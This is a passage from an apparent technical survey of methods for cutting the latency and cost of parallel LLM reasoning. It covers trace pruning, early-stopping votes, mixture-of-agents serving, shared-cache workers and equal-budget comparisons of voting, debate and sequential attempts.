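| Method | Waiting, in seconds | Generating, in seconds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 1,526 | 1,256 | 2,782 |
| Slim-SC | 1,155 | 983 | 2,138 |
| DeepConf, first 16 traces | 69 | 680 | 749 |
| DeepConf, other 48 traces | 194 | 726 | 920 |
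| STEP | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

DeepConf spent a total of 1,406 seconds generating text, longer than the plain vote, because it ran its two groups of traces one after the other. STEP was 645 seconds faster than DeepConf, saving 263 seconds by eliminating the wait for memory and 382 by spending less time generating text. Running all the traces in one group can therefore matter as much as managing the memory.

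STEP was faster and more accurate than the plain vote in all 15 combinations. The gain in accuracy seems to come from the weights. Liang and colleagues also used the scores to weight a vote over all 64 traces from Qwen3-4B, without pruning. This vote scored 90.0% on AIME 2025 and 69.2% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 88.3% and 68.5% for STEP with pruning. Pruning may thus have lowered accuracy slightly while making the wait much shorter.

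The time saved depends on how full the memory is. On GPQA-Diamond, where Qwen3-4B's traces are shorter, STEP reduced the time only from 252 seconds to 223. On a shared server, the same question could lose more traces at busy times. In a test with 32 traces per problem, accuracy showed no steady trend as the researchers varied the share of memory available from 50% to 90%, staying between 68.3% and 73.3%.

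### Pruning traces that resemble others

Slim-SC, by Hong and colleagues, prunes traces that resemble each other, whether or not they look promising. It splits each trace into thoughts at words such as "Alternatively" and "Wait". A small model turns each thought into a list of numbers, and the software uses these lists to compare thoughts across traces every three seconds. If two thoughts are nearly identical, it ends one of the two traces. In the recommended settings, pruning starts only after 20 of these three-second intervals, because many traces begin by restating the question.

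One way to choose which trace to end is at random. The other is to end the trace whose own thoughts are more alike, in the hope of keeping the one that has explored more ideas. With the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GPQA-Diamond, choosing by similarity cut the average time from 536 seconds to 296, and accuracy fell slightly from 63.0% to 62.5%. Choosing at random took 381 seconds and scored 63.5%.

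Pruning similar traces can distort a vote, because a vote relies on repetition. Suppose four of seven traces reach the right answer by the same standard method, while the other three reach one wrong answer by different routes. If the software keeps only one of the four similar traces, the wrong answer wins by three votes to one. Pruning is safer when wrong traces resemble one another more than right ones do. In one of Hong and colleagues' tests, 45% of the most similar pairs of traces were both wrong, 30% were both right and 25% were mixed.

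This did not protect accuracy in every later test. Park and colleagues found that Slim-SC averaged 70.3% across six models on the two AIME contests, compared with 75.0% for a full vote. The largest drop was on AIME 2025 with OpenThinker3-7B, from 73.3% to 50.0%, while the smallest DeepSeek model improved by 6.7 points on each contest. Park and colleagues replayed stored traces, whereas Slim-SC checks for similarity at timed intervals, so their version may have behaved differently. Liang and colleagues ran Slim-SC live and found no loss on AIME 2025 with Qwen3-4B, but on GPQA-Diamond accuracy fell by 3.2 points with that model and by 4.0 with Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

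*DeepPrune* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict whether two unfinished traces will end in the same answer. An ordinary similarity score for the first 700 tokens predicted this poorly, with an AUROC of 0.58. The team then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to compare the traces, and its best version had an average AUROC of 0.87 on traces from three other models.

DeepPrune uses these predictions to sort 512 unfinished traces into groups. It compares each trace with up to 20 members of every existing group, then adds it to the closest group or starts a new one. It then completes up to 20 traces from the largest group and takes a vote among them. If every trace is alone in its group, it completes 32 instead.

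The predictions therefore largely determine which answer wins the vote. Once DeepPrune has chosen the largest group, an answer found only in a smaller group cannot win. If the predictions are correct, the 20 completed traces will all give the same answer, so completing one would have been enough.

On AIME 2025 with Qwen3-32B, DeepPrune used 91.4% fewer tokens than a vote over 512 traces, and accuracy rose from 80.0% to 90.0%, a difference of three problems. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by 3.1 points with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and by 2.0 points with GPT-OSS-20B.

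DeepPrune completes at most 32 traces, but its baseline is a vote over 512. A plain vote over 32 randomly chosen traces would use about 6% of the baseline's tokens, less than the 8.4% that DeepPrune used in its best case. DeepPrune also has to run the comparison model many times. An operator should test the smaller plain vote first, since it requires no extra model and can run entirely in parallel.

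### Matching the rule to the system

The choice of method depends first on what the operator can read and control. If a service hides the reasoning text, the operator cannot use methods that inspect or extend that text while the model is generating it.

| Access needed | Rule | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers, and a way to cancel requests | Unbeatable lead | Any parallel vote that needs only the winning answer |
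| Final answers, and a way to cancel requests | First m of k | Spare capacity and impatient users, after a test for quick mistakes |
| Final answers | Small batches with a probability threshold | Costly tokens and users who can wait |
| Reasoning text as the model writes it | Funnel of Thoughts | Long traces, with more than 16 per question |
| A way to add text to a copy of a running trace | MARS | Hundreds of traces per question |
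| Internal states and control of the server software | STEP | Long traces that fill the accelerator's memory |

An operator should check how the provider bills cancelled requests before relying on them to save money. If the provider charges for a full answer anyway, stopping early only shortens the wait.

The benefit of ending a trace early depends on how busy the machine is. On a private machine with no other requests, ending one early saves some electricity and may speed up the remaining traces. Starting extra traces and taking the first few to finish can make good use of idle capacity on such a machine, as long as their caches fit in memory. On a busy server, extra traces delay other users, so small batches or pruning are more suitable.

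An operator should measure latency at the expected load, because the method that is fastest on an empty machine may not be the fastest when many questions arrive together. The unbeatable-lead rule can also run alongside pruning methods that end in an unweighted vote. In the Funnel of Thoughts example, 20 answers were saved and two traces were still running after the last checkpoint. If the leading answer was more than two votes ahead, the system could have replied without waiting for those traces.

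## Combining answers without waiting for the slowest model

A vote can stop early because software can calculate when the remaining answers can no longer change the result. The same calculation isn't possible for an aggregator, because the last answer to arrive may contain an argument that changes its conclusion. In the earlier problem of counting multiples of 3 or 5, 533 wins a seven-way vote as soon as four traces have given it. An aggregator that started at that moment might never read the two traces that explain why 533 is wrong.

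### Fewer layers and fewer calls

Leaving out a layer removes a round of waiting. In the earlier example with two layers of six models and a final call, dropping the second layer cuts the average wait from 44,500 steps to 27,250. The loss in quality can be modest. It was about four points on AlpacaEval in the original mixture-of-agents experiments.

*FinSAgent* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about company filings by making one parallel pass and then combining the results. It takes about 53% as long as a mixture that runs two rounds of answers and then a synthesis. The two systems also search documents differently, so the missing round may not explain the whole difference in time.

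A system can also decide after each layer whether to continue. In the Attention-MoA experiments, Wen and colleagues found that stopping early improved results when the maximum was two or three layers, because another layer sometimes made an answer worse.

When answers are short enough to compare, the system can skip the aggregator on some questions. In *MOSAIC*, Mitra, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sent each multiple-choice question to three models from a pool of six and tested two rules for when to skip the aggregator. The table gives accuracy, with the share of aggregator calls skipped in brackets.

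| Questions | Always aggregate | Skip if all three agree | Skip if at least two agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 63.2% | 63.4% (46%) | 62.6% (85%) |
| MedMCQA (medicine) | 59.7% | 59.7% (47%) | 60.0% (90%) |
| GPQA | 56.6% | 57.6% (37%) | 57.1% (87%) |

The aggregator added almost nothing when two models already agreed. On MMLU-Pro, the second matching answer arrived after a median of 260 seconds, compared with 465 seconds for all three answers. These times come from a batch of 2,100 questions on four GPUs, so they include queueing time and do not predict the wait for a single question.

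Skipping 85% of the aggregator's calls on MMLU-Pro only cut its running time from 1,515 seconds to 871. The remaining questions had the longest answers to read. The method also requires answers that software can match, so it can't be applied directly to essays or advice.

### Time limits and unfinished answers

The simplest way to limit the wait is to give each proposer a deadline. With six proposers and the same distribution of lengths as before, an average of 4.5 answers would finish within a deadline of 12,000 steps, and at least three would finish 96% of the time. Without a deadline, the slowest answer takes 17,250 steps on average.

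Real deadlines would remove slow models' answers more often than others, rather than removing answers at random. Mitra and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote an average of 3,289 tokens per question, compared with 518 for other models. A single deadline for all models could exclude the reasoning models from most hard questions, where they are most useful. Basing each model's deadline on its usual response time would prevent some of these exclusions. The effect of such deadlines on an aggregator's accuracy appears to be untested.

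Another option is to start only the proposers that are needed. *RouteMoA*, by Wang, Wu and colleagues, uses a small scoring model to choose them before any proposer runs.

The aggregator could also read whatever a slow proposer has written by the deadline. The closest test of this used ParaThinker, the model trained to write and merge parallel traces. Wen and colleagues tried merging the traces once the first had finished, once half had finished and once all had finished. Stopping every trace when the first finished gave the best results and used the least computation. The researchers suggest that equal lengths keep any one trace from dominating the merged text. An aggregator without this training may handle unfinished reasoning less well.

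### Starting with the first few answers: M1-Parallel

Most of the evidence on combining only some of the answers comes from agents that use tools. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes M1-Parallel, a system that gives several teams of agents the same task and each team its own plan. Each team is a copy of Microsoft's Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files, and write and run code. A team that fails starts again with a new plan based on the failures so far.

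M1-Parallel either returns the answer from the first team to finish and stops the others, or has a model write a final answer after reading every team's answer and log. The researchers used GPT-4o and three teams to test both methods on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools.

| GAIA level | Tasks | First team finishes | Second | Third | Extra tasks solved by combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
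| 1 | 53 | 125 s | 202 s | 301 s | 3 |
| 2 | 86 | 209 s | 311 s | 474 s | 5 |
| 3 | 26 | 360 s | 478 s | 622 s | 1 |

Taking the first answer was 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as running one team, solved about as many tasks and cost 1.7 to 1.8 times as much. With five teams, it was 1.8 to 2.2 times as fast and cost 2.2 to 2.6 times as much. Combining three answers solved the extra tasks shown in the last column but cost 2.5 to 3.4 times as much as one team. It was also slower than one team except at level 3, where attempts often ran until they reached a limit.

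Combining the first two answers to arrive would reduce the wait for teams by about a third at levels 1 and 2. Zhang and colleagues define this option, but their system waited for the slowest team, so they did not measure its effect on accuracy. They found that when the teams used Qwen3-32B, combining their work with the same model solved no more tasks than one team did, but using GPT-4o as the aggregator improved the result. Asking for different plans gave no clear advantage over repeating the same planning prompt.

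Xu, Tian and Jiang (2026) tested the missing case in *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They also built on Magentic-One and ran three attempts per GAIA task, but with Qwen-Plus. A judge model chose from either the first two answers or all three.

| Attempts | Level | First valid answer | Choice from first two | Choice from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
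| Different strategies | 1 | 35.7%, 201 s | 56.5%, 224 s | 51.9%, 338 s |
| Different strategies | 2 | 25.0%, 194 s | 32.0%, 262 s | 38.7%, 282 s |
| Same instructions | 1 | 39.0%, 136 s | 44.4%, 173 s | 56.7%, 212 s |
| Same instructions | 2 | 28.1%, 169 s | 30.8%, 204 s | 23.1%, 250 s |

Waiting for a second answer raised accuracy in every row. Waiting for the third raised it in two rows and lowered it in the other two, which suggests the results are quite noisy. No version exceeded 12% accuracy at level 3. The judge only selected an answer, so the results may differ for an aggregator that writes a new one.

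A single team scored 43.2% at level 1, higher than both versions that returned the first valid answer. M1-Parallel showed no such loss. Operators should therefore test the first-answer rule with the model that will run the agents, because some models may finish quickly by giving up.

### Faster-MoA: smaller groups and dropped models

*Efficient Mixture-of-Agents Serving* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) measured latency in a mixture of Qwen models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The baseline had nine proposers, a second layer of nine models that each read all nine answers, and an aggregator. The paper's system, Faster-MoA, arranges the calls as a tree. The nine proposers form three groups, a separate second-layer model reads each group's answers, and the aggregator reads the three results.

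A group can combine its three answers as soon as they are ready, though the final aggregator still waits for the slowest branch. The tree also makes only 13 calls instead of 19, and its models read 12 earlier answers in total instead of 90.

Faster-MoA can also drop models that are still running. When an answer arrives, the software calculates the probability of stopping as

Q = √(C × B), with B = 1 − |P − 0.7| / 0.7,

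where C is the average confidence of the finished answers, based on their token probabilities, and P is their similarity. The software then makes a random draw with probability Q. If C is 0.9, the chance of stopping is 95% when P is 0.7 but 72% when the answers are identical. The formula favours answers that mostly agree but still give the next model something to combine.

The tree alone cut latency by up to 62%. Starting to process answers before they were complete raised the maximum saving to 76%, and dropping slow models raised it to 90%. The full system's accuracy stayed within one point of the baseline on three benchmarks and was higher on two. The tests ran one question at a time on six GPUs.

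The stopping rule mostly drops the 32-billion-parameter model, which is both the strongest and the slowest. All the models come from one family, so the smaller ones may agree confidently on a mistake that the largest would have corrected. An operator could check for this by letting the dropped models finish on a sample of questions and counting how often their answers would have changed the result.

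### Processing early answers while others run

Before a model writes anything, it processes its prompt and stores the prompt's keys and values, a stage called prefill. An aggregator can do part of its prefill while the proposers are still writing. The finished prompt is the same as if the aggregator had waited, so it loses no information.

*FlashAgents* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) passes text to the next model in small pieces as it is written, so that model can start processing its input (prefill) before the text is finished. In a test with three reviewers and a model that combined their reviews, this cut latency by 40.3% when one job ran alone and by 14.7% when eight ran at once. The overlap can save no more than the shorter of the writing time and the prefill time. If the last proposer takes 60 seconds to write its answer and the aggregator's prefill takes two, the overlap saves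 at most two seconds.

The order of the answers in the prompt limits the overlap. A token's stored keys depend on its position, and the second answer's position depends on the length of the first. The software can process the first answer as it arrives but can't start on the second until the first is complete. It therefore makes sense to put the answer from the model that usually finishes last at the end of the prompt, provided that the order doesn't affect the aggregator's judgment.

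Reusing stored text at a new position removes some of this work. *KVCOMM* (Ye et al., 2025) cut the delay before the first token from about 430 milliseconds to 55 with five agents that each read about 1,000 tokens. At 100 tokens per second, however, each agent's 512-token answer would still take about five seconds to write.

The sequential form of Self-MoA, described earlier, can also use early answers. An aggregator combines a small group of answers, then combines the result with the next group. In the earlier example, three of the six answers are ready after about 8,100 steps. If the aggregator starts then and takes 3,000 steps to write each time, it has a draft after about 11,100 steps. The last proposer still finishes at 17,250 steps, so the final answer arrives at 20,250, no sooner than if the aggregator had read all six answers at once.

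This method gives the system a draft to return if time runs out. But if each combination takes 10,000 steps, the draft is not ready until after the last proposer has finished. Li and colleagues reported the method's accuracy, but its effect on latency remains untested.

### Passing on one step at a time

A model can also start reasoning from another model's unfinished answer. In *Streaming Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) send each step to the next agent as soon as it is complete. If A agents in a chain each write S steps of equal length, the chain takes as long as A × S steps when each agent waits for a full answer, but only S + A − 1 when steps are passed along immediately. Four agents with four steps each could finish up to 2.3 times as fast.

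The method also improved accuracy. When one agent fed two parallel agents and a fourth read both, average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 79.4% to 82.8% with Claude Opus 4.6 and from 70.5% to 71.7% with GPT-5.4. Yang and colleagues suggest that early steps are more reliable than late ones, so the receiving agent has begun its own reasoning by the time it sees the mistakes. Passing steps along scored 24 points higher than waiting for the full answer when they corrupted only the last steps, and 36 points lower when they corrupted only the first.

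The size of the gain is uncertain because a length limit or faulty answer extraction may have lowered the scores. Claude alone scored 67.5% on AIME 2025 in these tests, below the 81.3% that Qwen3-4B reached with one trace in Liang and colleagues' work.

### Hogwild! Inference

Hogwild! Inference, designed by Rodionov and colleagues, lets several copies of one model, called workers, read each other's text after every token. Each worker can use another's results before that worker finishes, and no separate aggregator is needed. The workers can divide the problem, check each other's steps or change plan as they write.

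The workers share one KV cache, arranged differently for each of them:

1. The first part holds the instructions, the problem and every finished paragraph, in the order in which the workers completed them.
2. The next part holds the other workers' unfinished paragraphs.
3. The last part holds the worker's own unfinished paragraph, which it continues.

When a worker finishes a paragraph, the software moves it to the end of the shared history, as in a group chat. This keeps each worker's latest text close to the others' current position. If each worker's text formed one long block instead, the latest steps could be thousands of tokens apart, and the workers would attend less to each other's text.

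The same paragraph therefore has a different position for each worker, which would normally mean recomputing its stored keys. Hogwild! avoids this by using a property of rotary position embeddings, the method most current models use to represent position. The model rotates each key by an angle proportional to its position, and does the same to the query, the list of numbers that the current token compares with the keys. Only the difference between the two angles affects the comparison. If ρ(x, i) means x rotated for position i, then

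ρ(q, i) · ρ(k, j) = ρ(q, i − j) · k.

The software can leave every stored key unchanged and rotate only the new query. If a block starts at position 5,000 for one worker, and that worker is writing token 5,400, the software compares the block with a query rotated for position 400. With n workers, this takes n(n + 1) query rotations per step, or 20 for four workers, however long the stored text is.

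The workers were not trained to collaborate. A prompt explains the shared cache and suggests that they work together. After every thousand generated tokens, the software starts a random worker's next paragraph with the question "Wait, am I doing redundant work? (yes/no):". Rodionov and colleagues added this because reasoning models often failed to notice that another worker had already found an error or solved the problem.

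The Hogwild! paper tested the method with QwQ-32B on 817 mathematics problems, giving every method the same limits on consecutive steps. At the limit, the model read all the workers' text and had to answer immediately. Hogwild! was more accurate than a single trace. Two independent traces, which the model also read together before answering, improved on one trace but did not beat Hogwild!. The comparison with independent traces is more informative, because two workers generate twice as many tokens as a single trace in the same number of steps.

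On one GPU, generating 16,384 tokens in total took 854 seconds with one worker, 454 with two and 239 with four. Batching would also speed up independent traces, so these times mainly show that sharing the cache adds little delay.

The method also worked with several other models on mathematics and programming, but not equally well. The Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters lost track of the task, as did the 4-billion-parameter model to a lesser extent. On physics problems, Qwen3-14B stopped improving after about 4,100 tokens because it replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. Larger models, too, sometimes failed to identify redundant work when asked.

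Hogwild! workers must all share the same weights, because one model cannot use another's keys and values, so Hogwild! cannot combine different models as a mixture can. It also requires control of the software that runs the model, which a commercial API does not provide. Because the workers read each other's mistakes as they write, agreement between them is weaker evidence of correctness than agreement between independent traces.

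## Choosing a method at equal cost

Nearly every method described so far beats a single trace in some test, but nearly all of them take more money or time. An operator needs to know which method gives the most accurate answers for a fixed amount of either.

### Why the number of calls misleads

Two methods that make the same number of calls can process very different numbers of tokens. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a three-round debate among three agents, which takes nine calls, with a vote among nine independent samples. Both generated about the same number of tokens, but the debate processed 3.4 times as many in total because the agents reread one another's answers every round. The debate took 1.6 times as long and was no more accurate than the vote.

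Prices show the same effect. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If a question has 200 tokens and each answer has 1,000, a vote over 16 answers costs $0.33. A mixture with five proposers and four layers also makes 16 calls, but it takes in another 55,000 input tokens of earlier answers, which raises the cost to $0.55. The same money would pay for a vote over 26 answers.

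### A protocol for fair comparisons

1. Set the budget in whatever the operator will run short of, usually dollars per question on a commercial service and accelerator time on a private machine.
2. Charge every call to that budget, including calls that read, judge or criticise answers and calls that fail.
3. Measure latency on the real server at the expected load, and record the slowest 5% of questions as well as the median.
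4. Test the best single model that the budget allows, answering once.
5. Test one longer trace from the model that the other methods use.
6. Decide before the test what the software will do after a tie, an unusable answer or a failed call.
7. Run every method on the same questions and compare the results question by question.

Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, also advise reporting unlike resources separately instead of merging them into one "budget".

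Methods with the same token limit can differ in cost. In Yang and colleagues' SELF-POT benchmark, two methods could each use up to four times the tokens of one answer. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on mathematics, writing three answers and having the model pick one cost $0.176 per problem, while criticising and revising a single answer cost $0.096.

A limit on reasoning tokens alone can leave out much of the text a method generates, because it doesn't cover visible output. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a single agent and as a chain of agents, with the same reasoning budget for each. With a budget of 100 tokens, the chain scored 46.2% and the single agent 33.3%, but the chain also wrote 527 words of visible text, compared with the single agent's 138. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 54.7% and the chain 51.6%.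 The researchers matched the budgets they requested because they found the provider's token counts unreliable, but an operator can compare the bills for the two methods.

Two simple methods produce a longer reasoning trace. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes blocking the token that ends the reasoning and adding the word "Wait" so that the model continues. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) allowed ten times the usual output and asked the model to try several approaches and check its work. On hard multiple-choice questions, this second method raised a Qwen model's accuracy from 57.3% to 66.7% with 619 tokens, while debate reached 60.7% with 17,401. On hard arithmetic problems, however, the same prompt lowered a Ministral model's accuracy from 24.7% to 18.7%.

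How a method handles failed calls can decide whether it beats a single answer. In SELF-POT's programming tests, five inexpensive models each wrote three programs per problem and then chose one. On average they scored 8.6 points lower than with a single answer, largely because the choosing call often returned no choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points at no extra cost. Each problem also came with small tests, called public examples. Choosing the program that passed the most of them gained 6.8 points and cost 12% to 49% less, because it needed no choosing call.

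Yang and colleagues compared a judge with a vote on the same sets of three answers to mathematics problems. The judge was right on 186 of 292 sets and the vote on 182, a difference that could be due to chance. The vote cost 12% to 21% less.

A single answer from a stronger model can be more accurate and cheaper than several answers from a weaker one. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 of the 60 mathematics problems at $0.103 each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 46 with one answer and 52 with three answers and a judge, at $0.176 each for the latter. The three answers were cheaper than Opus only at DeepSeek's off-peak price, about half as much, and were still less accurate. On programming, DeepSeek solved 99 of 100 problems with a single answer at $0.013 each, so extra answers could add almost nothing. Opus solved 93, and 99 once the researchers supplied a missing software library, so a gap between models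 can come from the test environment.

DeepSeek's rise from 46 to 52 could be due to chance. The judge's version solved six problems that the single answer missed, and missed none that the single answer solved. In a single comparison, luck would produce such a result about 3% of the time, but the researchers made 44 comparisons, so one of them could easily look this good by chance.

### Voting, debate and mixtures on the same questions

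*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) compared the main methods at up to about 20 times the estimated compute of one trace. The study used Llama 3.1 70B for every role and tested the methods on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro.

| Method | Best setting tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One trace | – | 64.3% |
| Vote | 10 traces | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
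| Mixture-of-agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 71.4% |

The model scored lower when it criticised and revised its own answer than when it produced a single trace. The table gives each method's best score within the cost range, so the methods are not compared at exactly the same cost. Voting scores levelled off at about ten traces, so adding more would probably not have closed the gap.

A much smaller mixture, with three proposers and one aggregator (four calls in all), did nearly as well, scoring 70.1%. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting when the budget is three traces or fewer, because even this mixture would exceed it.

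They also suggest using one more proposer than there are layers. On MMLU-Pro, all three settings that follow this rule (three proposers with two layers, four with three, and five with four) gave the best accuracy for their cost. Two of the three did so in each of two other tests, one on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, and one with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The rule gives a sensible first setting, but neighbouring settings often differ by amounts that could be due to chance.

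To see where the extra computation helped, the researchers sorted the questions by how many of 20 single traces got them right. The table averages the results of all the methods.

| Questions | Single traces that were right | Accuracy of one trace | Accuracy at 15–20 times the cost | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Over 75% | 94.4% | 96.6% | 2.2 |
| Medium | 25–75% | 53.0% | 61.5% | 8.5 |
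| Hard | Under 25% | 8.4% | 17.4% | 9.0 |

Most of the extra computation on easy questions had no effect. On hard questions, accuracy doubled but stayed low for a benchmark with up to ten options, where guessing scores about 10%. Some of the gain may come from how the questions were sorted, since a question can be classed as hard because its 20 traces happened to contain more errors than usual.

Using a larger model improved accuracy more than any of these methods. The 8-billion-parameter model stayed below 53% in every arrangement, including some that cost more than a single 70B trace. In the five-proposer mixture, replacing only the aggregator with the small model lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 69.6%, while replacing only the proposers lowered it to 52.9%. Adding weak proposers could also reduce accuracy. Three large proposers in two layers scored 70.1%, but three large and two small ones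 in four layers scored 67.5%. Both models ran in a compressed 4-bit form, which may have hurt the smaller one more.

### How far to trust the ranking

Each of these scores has a 95% interval of about three points either way, so the intervals for voting and the mixture overlap. The difference could still be more than luck, because all the methods answered the same questions. The mixture answered 27 more questions correctly than voting. By the rough test described earlier, this lead is more than luck only if exactly one of the two methods was right on fewer than about 182 questions. For the mixture's 14-question lead over debate, that count would have to be below 49. Wunderlich and colleagues do not report these counts. The mixture and debate also had two settings to adjust, while voting had only one, so they had more chances at a lucky high score.

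The comparison uses estimated rather than measured times. For both reading and writing, the formulas use whichever would take longer, doing the arithmetic or fetching the model's parameters from memory. With the researchers' figures for eight A100 accelerators and a batch of 16, writing a token takes about 0.18 milliseconds and reading one about 0.014. Writing therefore takes about 12.5 times as long as reading, whereas it costs five times as much at the Opus prices above. The mixture, which reads the most, would look less efficient at those prices.

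The formulas add up the tokens from all the calls. They don't account for the slowest call in a layer or for each layer having to wait for the one before. For 16 answers of 500 tokens, they give 1.4 seconds of writing time whether the answers belong to a vote or to a four-layer mixture. A vote run as one batch could finish writing in that time, but the mixture would need at least 5.6 seconds. The formulas therefore estimate the machine time a busy server uses fairly well, but are poor at estimating how long a user waits.

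Llama 3.1 is a 2024 model with no reasoning training, and the researchers leave reasoning models to future work. Reasoning models already check and revise their work within a trace, so another model's comments may help them less. This experiment gives operators a reason to test a small mixture against voting, but it does not show that the mixture will perform better.

### When reading leaves less room for reasoning

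Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, reached the opposite ranking of voting and debate. They gave each agent one fixed window of tokens for both reading and writing. With a window of W tokens, a question of q tokens, a fixed overhead of c and messages averaging m tokens, an agent in a group of n has

g = W − q − c − (n − 1)m

tokens left for reasoning. If the window is 2,000 tokens, the question and overhead take 250 and each message takes 300, an agent working alone has 1,750 tokens. In a group of four it has 850, and in a group of six only 250, which may not be enough to reach an answer. In a vote, every trace keeps the full 1,750.

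One study tested five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on four benchmarks. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 combinations of window and group size. Voting was clearly better in 57% of the combinations and debate in 0.5%, with no detectable difference in the rest. Many of these combinations share models and questions, so they amount to far fewer than 980 independent results.

The gap depended on the size of the context window, and for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K it fell below one point once the window reached about 6,000 tokens. In Wunderlich and colleagues' experiment, input did not reduce the space available for output, which helps explain the different ranking. Short questions rarely fill the context windows of current models, but an operator who sets one low limit on input and output combined creates the same problem.

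### Parallel or sequential attempts

The same number of tokens can produce either several separate attempts or a series in which each attempt builds on the last. The main argument for a series, given in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), is that once separate attempts have solved the easier problems, each further problem often takes exponentially more attempts. Two experiments on mathematics reached opposite conclusions.

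Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, tested five open models on two AIME contests and GPQA-Diamond, with three, six or nine attempts. Sequential attempts did better than parallel ones in 43 of 45 configurations, tied in one and did worse in one. But Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found that parallel attempts did better on AIME 2025 and on programming.

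| | Sharma and Chopra | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-OSS, Qwen3 Instruct, Kimi K2 | Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 |
| Limit per attempt | 4,096 tokens | About 32,000 tokens, or no set limit on reasoning |
| What a later attempt reads | Earlier reasoning and answers | Earlier solutions, with little or no reasoning |
| What the comparison keeps equal | Maximum output tokens | Number of solutions |
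| Final answer from a series | Vote over the attempts | Last solution |

The token limit per attempt probably explains much of the disagreement. With six attempts on AIME 2025, Qwen3-235B scored 30.0% in parallel and 76.7% in sequence. In Liang and colleagues' tests, single traces from the far smaller Qwen3-4B scored higher than both, but they averaged 22,700 tokens. A limit of 4,096 tokens may have cut off many of the parallel attempts, while six attempts in sequence could develop one solution over up to 24,576 tokens. If so, the experiment mostly compares one long trace with six short ones.

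Sharma and Chopra's budget also leaves out the tokens that later attempts reread from earlier ones. These would total 61,440 if every attempt used its full limit, although a cache would reduce the computation needed to process them. Their results are not fully consistent. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2024 with six sequential attempts, accuracy is 66.7% in the main comparison but at most 56.7% in the comparison of voting rules, which only matches the parallel score.

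Gu and colleagues' comparison has the opposite weakness. When a model could see its earlier solutions, it wrote much less new reasoning, sometimes averaging under 2,000 tokens in later attempts. Matching the number of solutions therefore gave the parallel method more tokens.

They tested three explanations for the gap. Taking a majority vote over the sequential solutions did not close it. Prompt length did not explain it either, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code did not lower Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy. The best-supported explanation was that models repeated themselves. Sequential solutions resembled one another more than parallel ones did, and some were copied word for word.

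Good feedback reduced this problem. The researchers showed the models the errors their programs produced on hidden tests, which users would not normally have. With this feedback, sequential attempts caught up for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, but not for a 7-billion-parameter one.

A model can also learn to give itself useful feedback. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-billion-parameter model to write, check and revise programs in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*. At 160,000 tokens per problem, revising one program repeatedly scored about 49%, while writing several and choosing the best scored about 45%. Scores from repeated revision levelled off at about 55%. Running 16 series of revisions in parallel raised the score to 61%, but took 7.6 million tokens per problem.

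An operator should therefore budget enough compute for a trace to finish before adding a second attempt. Beyond that, separate attempts are the better default for mathematics without feedback. Revision makes more sense when failed tests or a reliable checker can identify what is wrong and the user can wait.

### Inverse-entropy voting

Sharma and Chopra also introduced a weighted vote. For each attempt, the software calculates the average entropy of the token probabilities,

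H = −(1/K) Σₜ Σⱼ pₜⱼ log₂ pₜⱼ,

where K is the number of tokens in the attempt and pₜⱼ is the probability of candidate token j at position t. Entropy is low when the model strongly favours one token. The attempt's weight is 1/H, so three attempts with an entropy of 0.4 have a total weight of 7.5 and outvote four at 0.6, which total 6.7.

This rule matched or beat every alternative in 29 of 30 sequential configurations. In six parallel configurations, it beat a plain vote by 0.5 to 3.4 points, though each gain on AIME came from one question out of 30.

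### A short answer within a minute

Suppose a service answers numerical engineering questions, must reply within 60 seconds, and can spend $0.45 per question on Claude Opus 5.5 at the prices above. The model writes 100 tokens per second, and each trace has 2,000 tokens plus a random number that averages another 2,000, distributed as in the earlier examples. With a 500-token question, one trace costs about $0.08.

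| Option | Cost per question | Chance of a reply within 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One trace | $0.08 | 86% |
| Vote over five, waiting for all | $0.41 | 48% |
| Vote over five, counting those ready at 60 seconds | $0.41 | Over 99.9% |
| Three proposers and an aggregator | $0.33 | 7% |

The mixture is affordable but almost always late. A single trace long enough to cost $0.41 would take more than three minutes. The only serious alternative to a single trace is the vote that closes at 60 seconds, which will have at least three answers 98% of the time. If the first three agree, the software can reply after an average of 36 seconds.

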